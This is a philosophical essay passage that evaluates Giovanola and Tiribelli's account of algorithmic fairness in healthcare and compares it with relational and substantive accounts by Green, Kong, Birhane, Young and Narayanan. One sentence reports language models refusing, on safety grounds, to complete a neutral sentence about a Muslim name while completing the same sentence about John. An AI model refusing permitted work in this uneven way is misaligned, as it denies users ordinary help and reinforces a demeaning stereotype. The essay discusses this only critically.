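Giovanola and Tiribelli can answer the charge of vagueness by saying that they set out only to clarify the concept of fairness. They left the remaining work to engineers and policymakers, so it would be odd to blame them for not finishing it. This answer is good for most of the account but weaker for the ban, because a regulator cannot enforce a ban without knowing what counts as failing to meet a request.

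They could also reply that metrics depend on moral choices too, because someone has to choose an ideal of fairness before developers can turn it into a metric. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Hardt and colleagues say that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a system is fair. Sahlgren, in *When the Ideal Does Not Compute*, describes how developers turn an ideal of fairness into a metric and then treat any disparity as a measure of how far the model falls short of it.

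A metric also doesn't come with a threshold. In the care programme, group A's selection rate is 58% of group B's, but the hospital can't determine by arithmetic alone whether that is too low. US employment regulators have a rule of thumb that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. If that rule applied to healthcare, 58% would be too low. The 80% is a convention, and a health regulator could adopt similar conventions for notices and appeals. The objection still has some force, because once people have agreed on 80%, anyone with the data will get the same answer, while two auditors could go on disagreeing about whether a hospital had treated a patient as a particular individual.

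### Other ways to make such accounts usable

Other researchers with broad ideas of fairness have faced the same difficulty, and some have declined to reduce their ideas to a formula. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the impossibility results trap reformers because they look only at the moment of decision, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, draws partly on Elizabeth Anderson, as Giovanola and Tiribelli do. Under this approach, reformers would try to reduce both the social inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm that an unfavorable decision causes.

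In the care programme, the hospital would ask why group B has twice as much need, and whether ordinary care could be improved so that missing a place did less harm. Chouldechova's equation would still hold, but the choice between metrics would matter less because the base rates would be closer and mistakes would do less harm. Green's approach gives a hospital a clearer sequence of steps than Giovanola and Tiribelli do, although it too does not say how much reduction is enough. It also requires changes that the developer of a model usually has no power to make.

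In *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) extend Green's proposal to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. They cite a US case in which five Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost because the court would not consider race and sex together. In the care programme, group B's average could hide a similar problem. If half of those in need in group B were women, the model could find 90% of the men and 60% of the women and still average 75%.

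An audit by subgroup would reveal that gap. Mirsch and colleagues think such audits are useful but too narrow, because they can leave the causes of disadvantage untouched. They offer ten desiderata to orient practitioners and insist that these are not a checklist. They want practitioners to question, among other things, whether a system is neutral and how it uses protected attributes. Like Giovanola and Tiribelli, they accept that the right decision may be not to use a system. They also accept some vagueness in order to stay faithful to a complicated subject, and Giovanola and Tiribelli could defend their own account in the same way.

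Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, come closer to a test. They propose that a fair system must pass a formal audit and seem fair to the people it makes decisions about. They don't cite Giovanola and Tiribelli, but they describe much the same gaps in formal metrics, which they think may miss respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest a decision. They plan to combine a literature review with workshops and interviews, then run surveys and experiments. The project is still at an early theoretical stage and has no results.

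A hospital could use surveys of this kind to find out whether patients felt listened to, which an error rate cannot show. But as Lindermayr and colleagues recognise, people judge a system by their own understanding of how it works, and that understanding is often incomplete or wrong. A patient in the Obermeyer study who trusted her hospital might well have called its ranking fair without knowing that it was based on cost.

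## How does it compare with other relational accounts of algorithmic justice?

Giovanola and Tiribelli took the socio-relational part of their account from relational egalitarianism, which holds that equality is mainly about relations free of domination and inferior status, rather than equal shares. Other scholars of algorithms have drawn on the same tradition, and some have moved further from Rawls.

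### What fair shares leave out

Elizabeth Anderson's 1999 article is the best-known statement of relational egalitarianism. To criticize luck egalitarianism, she imagined a State Equality Board that sends compensation cheques to unlucky people, each with a letter explaining which of the recipient's defects the money makes up for. Even if the Board got every sum right, it would still insult the recipients.

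Algorithms can demean people without distributing anything. In *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, the philosopher Kong (2025) gives the example of translation from Turkish, which has a single pronoun for "he" and "she". Translation engines have often rendered a Turkish sentence about a doctor as "He is a doctor" and one about a nurse as "She is a nurse". No woman loses a job or a loan as a direct result, but Kong objects that the output reinforces the expectation that prestigious work belongs to men, and thinks it would do so even if most doctors were men.

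Kong sorts such harms using three hierarchies that Anderson described in 2012. In a hierarchy of esteem, public stereotypes expose a group to contempt. In a hierarchy of standing, institutions give a group's interests less weight, as when companies use face recognition that works poorly for Black women. In a hierarchy of domination, people live under the power of others who don't have to answer to them.

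Developers often respond to stereotyping by adjusting the proportions, for example by making half of the lawyers in generated pictures dark-skinned. Kong thinks this treats a problem with how groups relate to each other as a matter of each group's share. Removing bad outputs can fail too. Researchers found that language models refused on safety grounds to complete a sentence about Mohammed getting into a plane, but completed one about John by having him fly to Hawaii. The refusal prevented a harmful sentence but left the association between a Muslim name and violence in place.

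A defender of distribution could say that respect is a good like any other, which society should share out equally. Kong gives two replies, drawing on Anderson and the political theorist Iris Marion Young. The first, which seems right, is that people don't hold standing separately, because one group's superiority just is another group's inferiority. The second is that the demand for equal respect already relies on a relational principle, that all people are moral equals. This second reply proves less than Kong needs, because distributive egalitarians accept that principle too, as Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten point out in *Beyond Distributions*.

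Wegner and colleagues outlined a systematic review of "relational algorithmic justice" for a 2024 workshop. They connect it with a third wave of AI ethics, which examines power and social structure, following a first wave of guidelines and a second of mathematical metrics. They want researchers to ask, for example, how a system shifts power between an institution and the people it makes decisions about. Their 31 references include Birhane and Green but not Giovanola and Tiribelli, though their short abstract of early results is weak evidence of what a full review would find. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022), which deals with hiring, takes the more radical position that relational equality requires completely rethinking the existing formal models of fairness.

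### A hybrid account and its neighbours

Relational egalitarians tend to treat unfair distributions as a symptom of unequal relations. Marilyn Zhang's "Affirmative Algorithms" (2022) takes this view the furthest. According to Kong, Zhang argues that algorithmic fairness requires only relational equality, and focuses particularly on risk scores such as COMPAS. Zhang presented the paper in June 2022, a month after Giovanola and Tiribelli's healthcare paper came out, so neither paper is likely to have influenced the other.

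Giovanola and Tiribelli's hybrid account keeps Rawls's distributive principles, adds a right to justification, and derives both from respect. A patient who doesn't get the care she needs has a complaint about her share, even if everyone she dealt with treated her as an equal.

Kong's framework is also a hybrid. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane takes a quite different approach, which she calls relational ethics. She developed it in *Algorithmic Injustices* (2019), in a 2021 article, and in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022).

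| | Giovanola and Tiribelli | Kong | Birhane |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grounds equality | Everyone's equal moral worth, together with each person's status as a particular individual | Everyone's equal moral worth | People's dependence on their relations with others |
| What counts as a wrong | Disrespect, unfair shares, and decisions that nobody can justify to the person affected | Structural inequality, whether it shows up in shares or in a group's status | Harm to the most vulnerable, and the imbalances of power behind it |
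| What designers must do | Offer compensatory help, show patients their profiles and give reasons | Collect data with communities, help users question outputs and keep revising the system | Start from the people most harmed, and put understanding before prediction |
| Cites Giovanola and Tiribelli? | | Yes, once | Not in 2019 or 2021, before their papers appeared |

Kong cites the healthcare paper and Birhane's 2021 article as exceptions in a field that relies on distribution, but does not discuss either. Kong also presents the combination of distributive and relational equality as novel, although Giovanola and Tiribelli had combined them three years earlier. Kong's treatment of stereotypes and other harms to a group's status is newer.

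None of the three components in the healthcare paper covers these harms. The right to justification applies only when there is a decision and a person who can ask for the reasons behind it, and a translation engine that translates "doctor" as masculine has made no decision about anyone. Giovanola and Tiribelli could still call the output disrespectful, since they cite Andrea Sangiovanni's view that discrimination demeans people. But the obvious component to cover it would have been fair equality of relationship, which they had included in *Weapons of moral construction?* and then dropped.

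Kong offers less than Giovanola and Tiribelli to someone who has just received a decision. Kong takes domination seriously, and quotes Laurens Naudts's complaint that marginalised groups have no "actionable tools" for contesting the choices that shape their digital lives. But Kong's remedies mostly concern how developers build a system and how users interpret its output. One model is Masakhane, a project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries created and checked translation data for African languages. Such work could well improve a system, but a patient whom the system turns down still needs to know why, and Giovanola and Tiribelli give her a right to ask.

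The two hybrids also have different foundations. Kong treats distributive and relational equality as equally fundamental, because theorists who derive one from the other tend to neglect the derived one. Kong's example is Marxist theory, which treated racism and sexism as by-products of class exploitation. Giovanola and Tiribelli derive everything from respect, but they avoid this danger fairly well by keeping separate principles for distribution and for relations. In the healthcare paper, the relational side is more at risk of neglect because it has only one component.

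Birhane disagrees more fundamentally with Giovanola and Tiribelli. They accept that fair systems may look different in different countries, but their three components stay the same. *Algorithmic Injustices* describes fairness as a "moving target" that nobody can settle once and for all, so any definition has to stay open to revision.

Birhane also starts from the communities that algorithms harm most. The difference principle gives priority to the worst off too, but an official could apply it without consulting them. Giovanola and Tiribelli say that everyone should have an equal opportunity to help define the technological structures that shape society, but their practical proposals offer this only by letting individual patients ask for reasons or correct a profile once the system is already running.

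### Injustice without a culprit

Young argued that much injustice comes from ordinary social processes in which people follow accepted rules and pursue reasonable goals. These processes leave large groups with fewer options while others gain, and there may be nobody to blame. This is a problem for any account centred on respect for individuals, because such injustice can occur without anyone disrespecting anyone.

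Kong discusses a study of Uber that shows the difficulty. It traced women drivers' lower earnings to experience, speed and location, and concluded that neither the algorithm nor the customers had discriminated. In their textbook on fairness, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan reply that all three reflect burdens society places on women. Harassment drives some women off the platform before they gain experience, people judge women more harshly for driving fast, and fear for their safety keeps them away from profitable routes.

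Suppose one of these drivers had a right to justification and asked why she earned less. Uber could truthfully cite experience, speed and location, and show that it applied the same formula to everyone, but this explanation would not raise her pay.

Young made her argument long before 2022, and Kong uses it against theories that reduce equality to distribution. No published critic seems to have made it against Giovanola and Tiribelli. They have a partial answer to it, because Forst's principle applies to social structures as well as to dealings between individuals. The driver could demand a justification for a pay formula under which other people's harassment of women leads to lower wages for women, and "we treat everyone the same" might not be enough.

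Giovanola and Tiribelli also recognize structural injustice. In a footnote to their healthcare paper, they describe racial injustice as historically rooted and entrenched in institutions, and in her summary Tiribelli calls for compensatory tools to detect and mitigate disparities that are "deeply rooted in our society". Tiribelli's later work, which treats bias as evidence of unjust social relations, is even closer to Young's.

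The weakness is in the remedies, because compensatory help makes it easier for a patient to cope with unfair conditions without changing them. Even if a clinic paid for a taxi for every patient who asked, the district would still have no bus. None of the three tasks that Giovanola and Tiribelli give policymakers would change that.

Their use of Rawls raises a similar difficulty. Rawls wrote his principles for the basic institutions of a society, and Barocas and colleagues likewise think that this broad kind of equal opportunity has more to do with institutions such as education than with the design of a model. Giovanola and Tiribelli expect hospital software to do some of what a welfare state does. They could answer that healthcare algorithms, which they call new determinants of health, are becoming basic institutions. That is plausible for a system that controls access to care across a country,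 but much less so for one clinic's appointment software.

In *Theories of Justice, Respect, and Fraternity*, Giovanola (2025) answers a related charge, that liberal egalitarians care only about distribution and procedure and view the individual too abstractly. She argues that readers have overlooked a socio-relational and even communitarian side of Rawls. On her reading, this side centers on respect for persons, both as moral equals and as particular individuals, and that respect is grounded in fraternity.

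Rawls linked fraternity to the difference principle, which he compared to family members not wanting to gain unless the others gain too. On that reading, the difference principle is partly about how citizens regard one another, so Giovanola and Tiribelli lost less than it seems when they replaced fair equality of relationship with it. But appealing to fraternity does not answer Young's argument, because people who cared deeply about one another could still produce the Uber result if nobody noticed how their ordinary choices added up.

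### Opacity and the detailed profile

Under Carter's opacity respect, we must not look inside people to rank them, but respecting them as particular individuals seems to require looking closely at their lives. Giovanola and Tiribelli write that respecting people means "going beyond treating them as opaque only", so they appear to see opacity as a starting point that further knowledge can add to. The objection that these two demands conflict comes from a close reading of the healthcare paper, not from a published critic.

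Separating knowing from judging resolves part of the conflict. A nurse can learn that a patient cannot read without ranking her below anyone. In an algorithm, however, knowing leads almost directly to judging. In Giovanola and Tiribelli's example, an insurance system uses a fact about smoking to assign a low priority for subsidised care.

Their "explicitly" clause, under which patients get compensatory help if they ask for it, is a limited safeguard because, before a patient asks, the system has already used her sensitive attributes to work out whether she may need help. She can influence what the system does with this assessment, but she can't prevent the assessment itself. If she declines help, the hospital may still hold a record that describes her as probably in need.

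A stricter version would offer everyone the same list of services and use no sensitive data until a patient chose one. This would satisfy Carter, but patients who mistrust the hospital or have never heard of the services would be the least likely to ask, and many of them would be among the worst off. Giovanola and Tiribelli therefore have a good reason to let the system use sensitive data before patients choose, but they would have to admit that the difference principle sometimes outweighs opacity.

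Asking for help can also be humiliating. Jonathan Wolff, whom Giovanola and Tiribelli cite against luck egalitarianism, warned in 1998 that people may have to reveal things they find shameful to claim what they are due. A patient who wants help with an online form has to tell the hospital that she cannot manage it alone. If she then asks why the system had already marked her as needing help, an honest answer might resemble a letter from Anderson's Equality Board. The clause usefully protects her from help she doesn't want, but it does not make her opaque, because the system has still judged her abilities.

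### How much belongs under "fairness"?

Someone could accept everything Giovanola and Tiribelli ask for and still think that much of it belongs to justice or accountability rather than fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* does not list them in its bibliography, but it gives their account some support. It notes that philosophers use "fairness" both for distributive justice and for how one person ought to relate to another, which matches the two dimensions of their account.

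According to the same entry, some scholars reserve the word "unfair" for comparative complaints, in which what a person is due depends on how others fare. A right to reasons is different, because a hospital that never explained anything to anyone would wrong every patient while treating them all alike. These scholars would call that unjust but not, strictly, unfair. The entry covers both kinds of complaint, including the complaint that a system is inscrutable, and treats the choice of word as a side issue.

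The word can matter in practice, as a hypothetical case in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) shows. A clinician judges knee pain from X-rays with 90% accuracy for White patients and 70% for Black patients, and an algorithm has the opposite record. If their judgements are averaged, accuracy is about 80% for both groups. If the clinician assesses all the White patients and the algorithm all the Black patients, accuracy rises to 90% for both.

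Grote and Keeling discuss a hospital that uses a machine for Black patients and a doctor for White patients. They hold that a patient has a fairness complaint only if the final decision is unfair, which they test here by comparing accuracy across groups. The arrangement passes that test, but they still reject it because it could degrade Black patients. Giovanola and Tiribelli would also object, but they would call the arrangement unfair. The difference matters in an audit, because an auditor told to check only for fairness in Grote and Keeling's sense would have to approve it.

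Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, would rather give up the word "fairness" than broaden its meaning. He asks readers to imagine that COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. Even then, it might be unjust to jail people for crimes they had not yet committed, and defendants might have no way to challenge their scores. Narayanan classes explanation and appeal as procedural protections. He argues that companies resist these protections more than they resist statistical corrections because they have to pay people to provide them.

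Giovanola and Tiribelli could reply that a wider meaning of fairness would stop a company from claiming to be fair just because its product passed a bias audit. So far the evidence favours Narayanan. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed such audits, but as far as he knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. These companies benefit from the narrow meaning and have little reason to adopt a broader one just because philosophers recommend it.

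Narayanan also doubts that scholars should settle how much past injustice an organisation must repair. In 2016, reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as White residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen these areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust but thinks society has to decide, through democratic politics, how far Amazon should go to correct it.

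Giovanola and Tiribelli combine the difference principle with a right to justification, and the two may conflict. The difference principle requires the designers of a hospital's algorithm to favour the worst off, whether or not the public has agreed to it. The right to justification would let the public ask why. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say what should happen if citizens hear the reasons for the difference principle and reject it.
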